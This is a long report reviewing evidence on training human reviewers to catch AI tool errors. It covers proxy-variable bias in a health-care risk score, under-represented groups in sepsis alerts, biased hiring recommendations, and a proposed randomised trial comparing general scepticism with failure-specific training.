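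Any information about the AI's performance improved decisions, even the single figure of 80%. People judged better when to follow the AI if they saw its confidence or its accuracy for similar people, and accuracy for similar people seemed slightly more helpful. So a cue based on known weaknesses may add only a little to a confidence figure, which many models can produce anyway. But the researchers chose cases where both cues were above 80% or both were below it, which made it harder for either to outperform the other. Participants also learned the right answer after every case, which reviewers at work seldom do.

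The cues were deliberately imperfect. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 test cases, and the cues were reassuring on four of those eight, so someone who overrode the AI only when the cue was low would have caught at most half of its errors. Real cues may be no better, since the decision tree was right only 66% of the time on a balanced set of correct and incorrect predictions, where guessing would have scored 50%.

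If the tree recognises correct and wrong predictions equally well, it would flag about 40% of cases from an AI that is wrong on 20% of them, and the AI would be wrong on one in three of the flagged cases. If the AI were wrong on only 10% of cases, it would be wrong on about 18% of the flagged ones. In the 1,000-case example, a lower threshold broke even at an error rate of about 25% when both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, which is between these two rates. The same cue could therefore improve decisions in an experiment and make them worse in a workplace with a more accurate AI.

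### When recommendations did not help

The on-screen recommendations in the 2023 study by Mozannar and colleagues were also cues on the case. On the road images, people who saw them without lessons scored 81.4%, compared with 77.2% for people who had neither, but the difference could be due to chance. On the exam questions, they scored 5.2 points lower than people who had neither and took about six seconds longer per question. The lower score could also be due to chance (p = 0.10 after correction), but there was no sign of a benefit.

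Adding recommendations to the lessons didn't help either. Trained people who saw recommendations pressed the "Use AI" button on 66.5% of the road images, compared with 25.5% for trained people who didn't, but their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

Outlier warnings may have worked better because they were better cues. Software can easily check whether a value lies outside the range of the training data. The recommendations depended on clusters that often matched the true patterns poorly, and they were instructions rather than just information about the case. Inaccurate rules may also do more harm when shown on the screen than when taught in a lesson, since people can forget or ignore a lesson. The tasks differed too much to test any of these explanations.

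Mozannar and colleagues mention a similar approach by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, who in 2023 studied descriptions of how an AI behaves. That study used simulated AI models and invented descriptions, which is a good way to test whether people can use a description that is certain to be true. An employer also has to find accurate descriptions of a real tool, and the exam-question study may have failed at that step.

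### Can reminders replace memory?

Reviewers trained on specific failure modes have to remember the patterns, recognise when a case fits one and then act on it. A reminder could be a list of the patterns beside the screen, which helps only with remembering, or a cue on the individual case, which also saves reviewers from having to recognise the fit themselves.

Forgetting was probably not the main problem in these experiments. In the 2021 study, people could read their own lessons during the test and still left the AI many questions they should have answered themselves. Stringham's participants took the second test in the same session as the training, which lasted at most 75 minutes, but they still confused moral scenarios with sociology. A list of failure patterns on the wall would not have corrected either mistake. It might help more after several months, when people have forgotten some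 of the patterns, but none of these studies tested people that long after the training.

People may also stop acting on a lesson they still remember. Mozannar and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ming Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect diminished quickly once they had seen the model at work. A reviewer who has learned that a tool is weak on irregular incomes might similarly become less cautious after it gets several such cases right. The tool may be right on half of the cases in a failure pattern, so such runs will be common. A cue that appears on every case in the pattern could help reviewers stay cautious, unless they learn to ignore it.

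A cue can also cause automation bias. Reviewers may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the output is safe, and so commit errors of omission when the cue misses a problem. An endorsement makes that sign explicit. If a pattern covers 60% of a tool's errors, the other 40% will have no warning, and some may even have an endorsement. Staff would need to know how many errors the cue misses, and teaching them this is a form of failure-specific training.

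Whether an employer has to rely on reviewers' memory therefore depends on the pattern. The welfare office in the earlier example could flag irregular incomes automatically if its records contained each month's earnings. But software can't flag a pattern that only a person can see, such as an applicant's letter that contradicts the form. Reviewers would have to remember patterns like that and practise telling them apart from cases that only look similar.

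## Errors from proxy variables and under-represented groups

Most of the experiments on teaching failure patterns used patterns that people could find in the case itself, such as the topic of a question. Reviewers have fewer clues when a tool predicts a proxy variable (a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters) or when it learned from too few examples of an under-represented group. The output usually looks reasonable in both situations, and the error shows up only when someone compares many cases.

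### How a proxy produces errors

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues compared the scores from one widely used piece of software with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

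The error arose in four steps:

1. The health system wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but no database holds a single figure for need.
2. The developer chose a patient's total medical costs in the following year as a substitute, because insurers record costs for everyone.
3. The software learned to predict those costs from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and spending. It did not use race.
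4. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they got lower scores than White patients who were equally ill.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poor patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, even when they have insurance. Discrimination and lower trust in doctors may also reduce the care that Black patients receive.

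| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Costs in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The third shows that the two groups differed in health at the same score. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this kind of gap between the outcome that matters and its proxy as a source of outcome measurement error.

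Leaving out race didn't prevent the bias, because the spending records already reflected unequal access to care. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped either, since the software would only have predicted costs more precisely. Changing what the software predicted did help. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores if the model predicted costs and 26.7% if it predicted active chronic conditions.

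### How scarce data produces errors

Many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This software can perform worse on patients who differ from those in its training data (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*). It may then miss more cases in some groups and raise more false alarms in others.

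Suppose a developer trains a sepsis alert on 10,000 hospital admissions, including 1,000 patients with sepsis, only ten of whom were pregnant. Pregnancy normally raises the heart rate and white blood cell count, which doctors use to recognise sepsis, so a good alert would need different limits for pregnant patients. Ten cases are too few to learn those limits from, and they hardly affect the training, which adjusts the software to reduce errors across all patients. Missing all ten would lower the alert's overall sensitivity by only one percentage point.

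Ordinary testing can easily miss the weakness. Suppose the test data have the same mix of patients, and the alert detects only six of the ten sepsis cases in pregnant patients but 85% of the cases in other patients. Its overall sensitivity is still 84.8%. If the developer analyses pregnant patients separately, the 95% interval for the alert's sensitivity in that group runs from 31% to 83%, too wide to distinguish a serious weakness from a slight one.

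Reviewers need different advice for the two kinds of error. The cost-based score is usually too low for people who get little care for their illnesses, so a reviewer who recognises such a patient knows to correct it upwards. The sepsis alert can be wrong in either direction for a pregnant patient, so the reviewer knows to doubt it but not which way to correct it. More data would improve the alert, but the cost-based score needs a different target.

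### Why one case reveals so little

A doctor who sees a Black patient with five chronic conditions and a score at the 97th percentile has no obvious reason to object. Black patients with that score have, on average, one more condition than White patients. That is a large difference between averages, but it is probably small compared with the differences between individuals. If the standard deviation among patients with that score were 2.5 conditions, which is a guess, about a third of the White patients would have at least as many conditions as the average Black patient.

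With that much variation, someone would need to compare about 100 Black and 100 White patients with similar scores to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If a doctor had 2,000 patients with the same mix as the hospital's, 60 of them would be in the top 3% of scores. About 11 of those 60 would be Black, so the doctor could not find the pattern in that practice alone, even with perfect notes.

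The same is true of the sepsis alert. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 85% to 60% takes about 20 pregnant patients with sepsis, and detecting a drop to 75% takes about 110. A doctor who sees one such patient a year would need decades to detect either drop, and each missed case would probably look like bad luck with a difficult diagnosis.

Reviewers also can't correct a score they never see. The health system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer explained in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* that the rest "never got considered". Some of them were presumably ill people whose low spending had pushed their scores down. Training doctors could not have helped these patients unless the health system also changed which cases doctors reviewed.

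### What doctors did with the biased score

The hospital's records show which patients the doctors chose from those they considered. Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolment with simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| Who gets the places | Black patients enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Patients drawn at random at each score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
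| Patients predicted to be sickest at each score | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Patients predicted to be sickest, whatever their score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

(The first three rows have the same enrolment rate at each level of the score. The last column shows how much of the chronic illness among all patients in the study belonged to those enrolled.)

The share of Black patients among those the doctors enrolled was only 0.9 percentage points higher than a lottery among patients with similar scores would have produced, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of patients at each score but choosing the sickest would have raised the share by 8.6 points over the lottery.

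This comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled, and doctors may have chosen patients who seemed likely to benefit over those with the most conditions. It also doesn't show why they corrected so little. They may have mistaken the score for a measure of illness, or they may have known what it predicted but lacked the time to investigate. Teaching them about the proxy would help only if they had misunderstood the score.

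### Copying a biased recommendation

Experiments can show what people would have decided without the biased tool. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study led by the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist job applicants with a simulated AI. Each screen showed two White candidates, two equally qualified candidates who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five. They worked first without AI, then with recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided.

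| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One White candidate and one other | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Both White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Both other candidates only | 9% | 14% |

(The figures are the estimated shares of shortlists with two White candidates and one other. Shortlists that included the unqualified candidate do not count.)

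People showed no significant racial preference when deciding without AI, but they closely followed the AI's bias, whichever group it favoured. When that bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations.

They also had little chance to notice a pattern, because each person saw only one completely one-sided screen. An unbiased tool that recommended two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White ones a sixth of the time, so a single such screen is no evidence of bias. Five in a row would be strong evidence, since chance would produce them less than once in 7,000 attempts. The candidates were also equally qualified, so following the AI never meant picking someone who looked unsuitable.

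A low opinion of the AI protected participants from its bias in some cases but not others. Among those who said its recommendations had not been important to their decisions, choices shifted by only 4% on average when the recommendations matched the common stereotype, with White candidates in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones. When the recommendations reversed the stereotype, their choices shifted by 49%. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people resist a bias they expect more easily than one they have never heard of. Trainers should therefore tell reviewers which group a biased tool favours and in what kind of case.

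Such a lesson might work. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. But people who notice a bias on their own may differ from those who learn of it from a trainer.

Other experiments found that biased advice affects people who make such decisions for a living. In a study of human oversight by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals in human resources and banking were about as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded. People who received no recommendations made unbiased decisions.

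Explaining the AI's predictions doesn't reliably solve the problem. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians diagnostic cases with predictions from a systematically biased model. The predictions made the clinicians less accurate, and adding explanations did not correct this. Such an explanation covers only one prediction, so it doesn't show that the model makes the same mistake on a whole group of patients.

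### A general exercise about bias

Wilson and colleagues also tested an exercise that many employers use in unconscious bias training, the implicit association test. People sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and differences in their speed indicate which ideas they associate. This version measured associations between racial groups and high or low social status, and took about five minutes. Participants did it either before or after choosing candidates.

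People who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. They favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13% more, and Asian candidates for low-status jobs about 13% less. The interaction between test order and job status was significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was. People's scores on the test did not predict their decisions, so the benefit may come from thinking about stereotypes rather than learning about one's own.

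These figures combine all the conditions, including those with no AI or balanced recommendations. They show that the exercise changed which candidates people preferred, but not that it helped them recognise a biased recommendation. If a tool already favoured Black candidates for high-status jobs, the same shift in preferences would add to the tool's bias. The exercise, like a general warning, does not teach people where the tool errs.

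### Bias that outlasts the tool

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. The study used the same invented disease and tissue samples as their later experiments on warnings. The pretend AI was always wrong about one kind of sample and right about the rest.

In one experiment with 199 people, those with AI support got 35% of the affected samples wrong, compared with 6% for those without it. After the AI was switched off, the first group still got 18% wrong and the second 5%. In another experiment, 197 people worked both with and without the AI, some starting with it and others without it.

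| Order | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then without | 37% | 33% |
| Without AI, then with | 7% | 37% |

(The figures are error rates for the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.)

People who started with the AI made almost as many errors after it was removed as they had while using it. Those who started alone had shown they could do the task, but they still followed the AI once it was introduced. Noticing errors didn't solve the problem either, as 81% of participants said they had noticed some.

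The bias also spread to new cases. Some samples in the phases without AI had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. People who had already used the AI put 74% of these samples in the category that matched its bias, compared with 53% for people who had not used it yet.

The bias concerned a kind of image rather than a social group. The second phase followed immediately, so the effect might fade within a day. Nobody told the participants which answers had been wrong. Still, staff may not return to their old judgement as soon as their employer replaces a biased tool.

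### What a reviewer would need to see

The most useful fact to give doctors about the cost-based score is that it predicts cost. Doctors can easily read the score as a measure of illness if the screen shows only "high risk", whereas "expected cost next year: $5,000" would at least make them ask why a sick patient costs so little. A developer can provide this information without any research, and it applies to every patient.

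Reviewers can use error rates by group to judge how serious the problem is. The errors have to be measured against the outcome that matters, because the cost-based score looks fair when judged on costs. For example, a doctor could learn that at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients have 4.8 active conditions on average and White patients have 3.8. But these averages don't show which patients' scores are too low.

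Reviewers need a sign of poor access to care in the patient's own record. In the hospital's data, Black patients averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year and White patients 0.19, but Black patients had fewer outpatient visits (4.3 compared with 4.9). They also had lower costs for outpatient specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Several emergency visits and few planned appointments may therefore be a sign that a patient's illness goes untreated until it becomes urgent.

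A general warning can't supply the missing fact about the tool, but the evidence about the patient may well be on file. Obermeyer and colleagues measured illness from diagnoses and test results in the hospital's own records, so in many cases a doctor who knew what to look for could have found the same evidence. This is harder with patients who see doctors so rarely that their conditions haven't been diagnosed, because the number of recorded diagnoses is also a poor proxy for their health.

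A lesson for the care-management programme might therefore combine a cue, a check and an action:

> The score predicts how much a patient's care will cost next year, not how ill the patient is, so it is often too low for people who are ill but get little treatment. Look for patients with two or more emergency visits in the past year and few planned appointments. Before you rely on the score, count their active chronic conditions and read their latest blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney results. If results are missing or old, order new tests, and ask whether anything has kept the patient from getting care. Recommend the programme if the patient has four or more active conditions or a dangerous test result, even if the score is low. Otherwise, use the score as usual. Follow the same steps for patients of every race, and write down your reason whenever you depart from the score.

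The limit of four conditions is close to the average of 3.8 for White patients at the automatic cut-off. The number of emergency visits is only a guess, and a hospital would have to test the cue on old records to see how many of the wrong scores it covers and how often it flags correct ones. Practice cases should include near misses, such as a healthy young man who went to the emergency department twice with sports injuries and whose score is low because he doesn't need the programme.

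The invented sepsis alert needs a different text:

> The developer trained this alert on very few pregnant patients with sepsis. In pregnancy, the alert may miss sepsis or raise a false alarm. Assess every pregnant patient by the maternity unit's own criteria before you look at the alert. If your assessment and the alert disagree, call the obstetric team.

Pregnancy is usually on record, so software could show this text at the right moment or withhold the alert. The cue for poor access takes more judgement, but software could also count emergency visits and planned appointments. In both cases the doctor needs a better source of information than the tool, so the lesson has to include one.

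### The nearest thing to a test

In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) studied training for child welfare workers who screen reports of possible maltreatment with the help of an AI prediction. The AI's target differs from what the workers care about, so a prediction can be accurate for that target and still not settle whether the agency should investigate. Kawakami and colleagues use the term "critical use" for the ability to weigh such a prediction against knowledge that the AI lacks.

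In a randomised online experiment, people with no experience of the work practised AI-assisted screening quickly and without consequences for real families. They came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations drew on written accounts of each family's situation, which the AI did not have. This suggests that practice can teach people where to look for information the AI lacks.

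The experiment recorded decisions and compared them with what experienced workers do. There was no agreed right answer for each case, so a catch rate or a wrong-override rate can't be calculated from the results. Experienced workers may also share mistakes or prejudices, and training that makes novices resemble them would pass those on.

In none of these experiments were people taught about a specific proxy variable, or a subgroup for which the AI is less accurate, and then tested on whether they caught more of the resulting errors without overriding more correct outputs. Trials of training on other failure patterns suggest that such training might help, but people in them also applied the lessons too widely. The sample lesson is therefore inferred from how the errors arise.

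A trial could use old patient records. Doctors would receive either the sample lesson or a general warning of equal length, then decide who needs the programme with the cost-based score on the screen. Independent doctors who had not seen the scores would judge each patient's need from the full record and later test results. The records would have to include White patients with poor access to care and Black patients with good access, to show whether doctors had learned the cue or were simply raising the scores of Black patients.

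### Correcting by group membership

A reviewer who hears that a tool underestimates Black patients' needs may raise every Black patient's score. This would reduce the gap in averages, but it would give extra help to some people who don't need it and none to a White patient who can't get to a clinic. In hiring, an employer who chose applicants by race to offset a biased tool might also break discrimination law.

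Group membership is often a weak guide to individual errors even when the unfairness is severe. Suppose a tool is wrong on 20% of one group and 10% of everyone else, a disparity an auditor would rightly object to. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, extra overrides broke even only when about 25% of the outputs were wrong, so overriding more often for this group would add more errors than it corrected. If a missed error is three times as bad as a wrong override, the break-even point falls to about 10%, and the extra overrides reduce the total harm. But the reviewer would still be treating people differently because of their group, which may be unacceptable whatever the total.

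A cue based on access to care avoids part of this problem, because it applies to everyone and relates directly to why the score is wrong. It won't remove the whole racial gap, since some of the difference in spending may come from discrimination or distrust, which can affect even a patient who has plenty of appointments. With the sepsis alert, pregnancy itself has to be the cue, because it changes what normal test results look like. Few people would object, as doctors already use different limits in pregnancy and the advice leads to a better examination rather than an automatic correction.

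Reviewers may also be biased themselves. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which applications with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Participants in Wilson's study showed no significant racial preference without AI, but an online exercise with equally qualified candidates may not bring out the prejudices of a real workplace. Reviewers who have more freedom to override the AI also have more room to act on such prejudices. An employer can limit this by requiring a written reason for each override and comparing override rates between groups.

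Human discretion doesn't always make outcomes less fair. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which child protection workers had access to an algorithm when deciding which reports to investigate. Access reduced both maltreatment-related hospital admissions and the agency's surveillance of Black children. The trial didn't test training, so it doesn't show whether training the workers would have improved the results further.

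### Fixing the tool or training the reviewer

Many people would argue that employers should find these errors by audit and correct the software, rather than ask reviewers to make up for them. The care-management study strongly supports this view. Changing the target from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while doctors' decisions barely changed it. A better score also helps patients whom no doctor reviews, and it works equally well however busy the doctors are. An auditor with thousands of records can see a gap that a single doctor would never detect.

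This argument assumes that somebody carries out the audit. New York City's Local Law 144 bans automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias and the results are public, according to *BiasLab* (2026). But *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) notes that few laws require such audits, and Wilson and colleagues report that independent audits of hiring tools are very rare.

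An audit can also miss the bias if it uses the same proxy as the tool. In the published comparisons, the costs of Black and White patients with similar scores differed by only 3% to 4%. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs equally well for both groups would have approved it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had diagnoses and test results. Someone has to suspect that costs are the wrong measure, and a doctor who often sees very sick patients with low scores is well placed to do so.

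Auditors also have difficulty measuring errors in under-represented groups. If the test data include only ten pregnant patients with sepsis, the auditor's estimate will have the same wide margin of error as the developer's. Combining records from several hospitals would narrow that margin, but until then nobody knows how well the alert works in pregnancy. Reviewers can already respond to this uncertainty by assessing these patients independently.

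Training is therefore most useful while a known error is waiting to be fixed, and when the tool's data will never include the missing information, as with the written accounts in child welfare. If the developer could soon change what the tool predicts, doing so is better than training reviewers to work around it. Reviewers who keep correcting the same error by hand may also make the problem seem less urgent.

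Reviewers can help the auditors if the employer collects their reasons for overriding the tool. One doctor's note that a patient is "much sicker than the score suggests" does not prove that the tool underrates a whole group. A hundred such notes from a large hospital, compared with the records of patients whose scores the doctors accepted, could show a specific pattern for the auditors to test. The comparison is essential because the notes alone reflect which errors doctors happen to notice.

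Once the developer has corrected the tool, some staff may keep raising scores that are no longer too low. Others may keep making the old tool's errors themselves, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. An employer could find out which of these problems its staff have by giving them a short set of cases to judge without AI, and the right answers afterwards.

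## Direct comparisons and the trial that is missing

The best evidence for choosing between the two kinds of training would be an experiment that randomly assigned reviewers of the same AI tool to one or the other. Five searches (two of a preprint archive, one of the medical database PubMed and two of the open web) found no such experiment, but one may well exist, since that is a small number of searches. The closest studies come from air traffic control and driving.

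### Rerouting aircraft

Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, asked 16 volunteers at a research centre of the US Federal Aviation Administration to reroute aircraft around storms. None had done this work before. In each of ten scenarios, they had four minutes to find new routes for five flights while also answering messages and reporting congestion elsewhere. In eight scenarios, a decision aid recommended either one or three routes per flight. When it recommended one, that route was the best for four of the five flights in reliable scenarios and for none in unreliable ones.

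All participants learned that the aid's reliability would vary from scenario to scenario, which is a form of general scepticism. Eight of them also saw three slides explaining when to trust it. The aid used one of two algorithms, one that worked well for eastbound flights and one that worked well for westbound. These eight kept a printed card with the rule, and the software announced the direction and the algorithm before each scenario.

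The two groups chose equally good routes when they had few messages to deal with. When they were busy, the group that knew the rule chose better routes (p = 0.01). Across all the scenarios with the aid, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.09). People who knew the rule reported relying on the aid much more in reliable scenarios than in unreliable ones, while the others reported relying on it about equally in both.

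Woroch and colleagues conclude that the rule saved people from evaluating every route so thoroughly. This is encouraging for busy workplaces, but it doesn't show that the rule helped people reject bad recommendations. They found no significant evidence that the benefit was larger when the aid was unreliable, so it may have come just as much from accepting good recommendations quickly. The study scored the routes people chose, and we can't calculate a catch rate or a wrong-override rate from those scores.

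The study also compares general scepticism with general scepticism plus a specific lesson, so it can't show how well the specific lesson would work alone. Each group had only eight people. They had the card in front of them and the relevant facts on the screen, so they hardly had to remember the pattern or work out whether a case fitted it.

An earlier experiment had a less favourable result. *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) studied air traffic controllers who used an automated tool to look for aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool was less reliable when some aircraft departed from their flight plans, and one group learned this beforehand. That group detected more real conflicts than the controllers who did not know, but it also reported more false ones, and its overall performance was no better. The lesson seems to have made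 the controllers more willing to report a conflict without making them better at telling real conflicts from false ones. No group received a general warning, so the experiment only compares a specific lesson with no lesson.

### Two videos for drivers

Cars with driver assistance raise a similar training problem. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance steers between the lane markings. The driver has to take over when either fails. In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) compared two training videos about these systems in a study of 62 drivers in Canada. About half of the drivers had used both systems.

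Both videos lasted about eight minutes and began by explaining how the systems work. The limitation-focused video then listed 41 situations in which one of the systems might fail. The responsibility-focused video stressed that the driver must keep watching the road. It acted out two failures, each shown once with a distracted driver who crashed and once with an attentive driver who didn't.

Participants watched 16 short clips of real traffic before the video, straight after it, and four to nine weeks later. For each clip, they said what they would do if they were using both systems. In half of the clips, the driver needed to take over.

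The two groups did not differ significantly in d′, which here measures how well people distinguished clips that required a takeover from clips that didn't. Straight after training, people who had seen the long list were more inclined to take over, whether or not they needed to (p = 0.007). This difference was no longer significant some weeks later. The long-list group also trusted the systems less in clips where the systems could handle the situation.

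The list of 41 failures therefore had much the same effect as a general warning. That fits the earlier argument that a list of failure patterns has to be short enough to remember. Drivers in the limitation-focused group complained most often that the systems had too many limitations, and one concluded that they were usable only when "everything is perfect".

A later driving-simulator experiment favoured the responsibility-focused approach more clearly. It compared both kinds of training with no training, in a car that monitored the driver's attention. DeGuzman reports that drivers with responsibility-focused training took fewer long looks at a distracting task and took over sooner when a conflict developed. Limitation-focused training had no such benefit. But *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) reports added benefits for events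 that the training had covered. Responsibility-focused training may therefore have worked partly because it taught a few failures vividly.

These experiments don't establish which kind of training is better for reviewers. One video listed failures and the other acted them out, so they differed in form as well as content. A driver who takes over unnecessarily usually loses little, whereas a reviewer who overrides a correct output may make a wrong decision. Results also vary within driving research. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) found no evidence that any type of training it tested significantly improved decisions about switching the systems off where they would not work reliably. It found some inconclusive signs that practice in the car helped most in situations like those in the training, while videos helped in a wider range.

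### One group short of an answer

Several experiments on reviewers lack only one group needed to compare a general warning with a specific lesson of similar length. Bahner and colleagues warned everyone and let half of them practise with missed alarms, so they compared hearing about failures with experiencing them. Mozannar and colleagues compared lessons on failure patterns with no lessons or with practice alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis with or without the standard warning that it can make mistakes.

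Vicente and Matute came close to a direct comparison in their 2026 experiments on tissue samples. They tested a stated error rate and a general warning in separate experiments, but no message described the samples that the AI got wrong. The third experiment would have been a direct test if another group had read that the AI often mislabels samples with slightly more dark cells than light.

That group would have needed about 80 people, like the others. Groups of this size would probably have been large enough to detect the difference if people had followed 15% of wrong labels under the specific message, compared with 32% under the general warning.

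The test would still have favoured the specific message, because the AI mislabelled every sample of that kind and people could have reversed its label without looking at the cells. In a fairer version, the AI would mislabel only half of those samples. People would have to judge each one, and the researchers could count how many correct labels people rejected.

### Warnings about false news

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) tested general and specific warnings about false news in the same experiment. Participants judged the accuracy of true and false headlines. Some first read a general warning about misleading articles, while others saw tags such as "Rated false" on individual headlines. Both made people less likely to believe the false headlines. The general warning also made them less likely to believe true ones, whereas the tags did not reduce belief in headlines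 without a tag.

Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar side effect in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Media-literacy tips and other common measures against misinformation reduced belief in false information, but also in accurate information. We would expect this if general scepticism makes people more ready to doubt anything they read.

The results are weaker evidence of how well failure-specific training works, because a "Rated false" tag marks a headline that fact-checkers have already examined, while the training gives reviewers only a pattern to look for. The readers also had no case file to check, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to how much a warning would change a reviewer's decisions.

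### Designing the missing trial

The welfare office in the earlier example, whose tool often errs on irregular incomes, would be a good setting for the missing trial. Several such offices could randomly assign their caseworkers to four groups and give each group one hour of training.

| Group | First half-hour | Second half-hour |
|---|---|---|
| No AI training | Unrelated lesson | Unrelated lesson |
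| General | General scepticism | Unrelated lesson |
| Specific | Irregular incomes | Unrelated lesson |
| Both | General scepticism | Irregular incomes |

The unrelated lessons keep the total time equal without giving anyone a longer version of either kind of training. If the "both" group had to fit everything into half an hour, a poor result might only mean the lessons were too short.

The general and specific lessons should also take the same form. Each could have a one-page text and ten practice cases, with the right answers given afterwards. Both lessons would contain the same number of AI errors, but these would follow no pattern in the general lesson and would mostly concern irregular incomes in the specific one. The specific lesson would also include a few near misses to show where the pattern ends.

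The comparison will be unfair unless the general lesson is a good one. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), people disliked vague statements such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct advice such as "double-check for accuracy", though both count as general scepticism. Their preferences don't show which wording leads to better decisions, but caseworkers may pay more attention to advice they find useful.

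The caseworkers would then judge 100 old applications with known answers. Twelve would involve irregular incomes, and the AI would be wrong on six of those. It would also be wrong on four of the other 88. As at work, the caseworkers would see the AI's suggestion from the start and get no feedback. They would take such a test before the training, the day after it and again eight weeks later, with new applications each time. In between, they would use the tool in their normal work.

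The main outcomes would be the catch rate and the wrong-override rate, reported separately for irregular incomes and for everything else. Results on the four untaught errors would show whether caseworkers check less carefully outside the taught pattern or become more suspicious there too. Researchers should also record the final decisions and the time taken. They need to decide before the trial how much worse a missed error is than a wrong override, so that they can't later choose a ratio that favours the result they want.

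The untaught errors might be harder to spot than the taught ones. If the tool has two failure patterns of similar size, half of the specific group could learn one and half the other. The same applications would then contain taught errors for some caseworkers and untaught errors for others.

### How many reviewers it needs

In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the sceptical reviewer caught 45% of the AI's errors and the reviewer with failure-specific training caught 53%. Suppose the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If every decision were independent, the number of wrong outputs needed in each group would be:

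n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.53, n is about 610. But decisions by the same person are not independent. Someone who always goes along with the AI will miss nearly all ten errors, so ten decisions by one person tell us less than single decisions by ten people. If each reviewer sees m outputs of the relevant kind, and the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer is ρ, the number of reviewers needed in each group is:

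reviewers = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

With ten wrong outputs per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 610 × 1.9 ÷ 10, or about 116 reviewers. The same calculation works for each of the other outcomes.

| Outcome (outputs per reviewer) | General | Specific | Independent outputs needed | Reviewers per group if ρ = 0.1 | Reviewers per group if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, all errors (10) | 45% | 53% | 610 | 116 | 390 |
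| Catch rate, taught pattern (6) | 45% | 69% | 63 | 16 | 42 |
| Catch rate, other errors (4) | 45% | 30% | 160 | 52 | 112 |
| Wrong-override rate (90) | 5.0% | 2.9% | 1,300 | 143 | 786 |

(The expected rates come from the earlier example, not from an experiment.)

Even with a correlation of 0.1, 116 reviewers per group would be too few to measure the wrong-override rate reliably. The trial would need about 143 per group, or 572 in total. If a fifth of those who started missed the final test, it would have to start with about 715.

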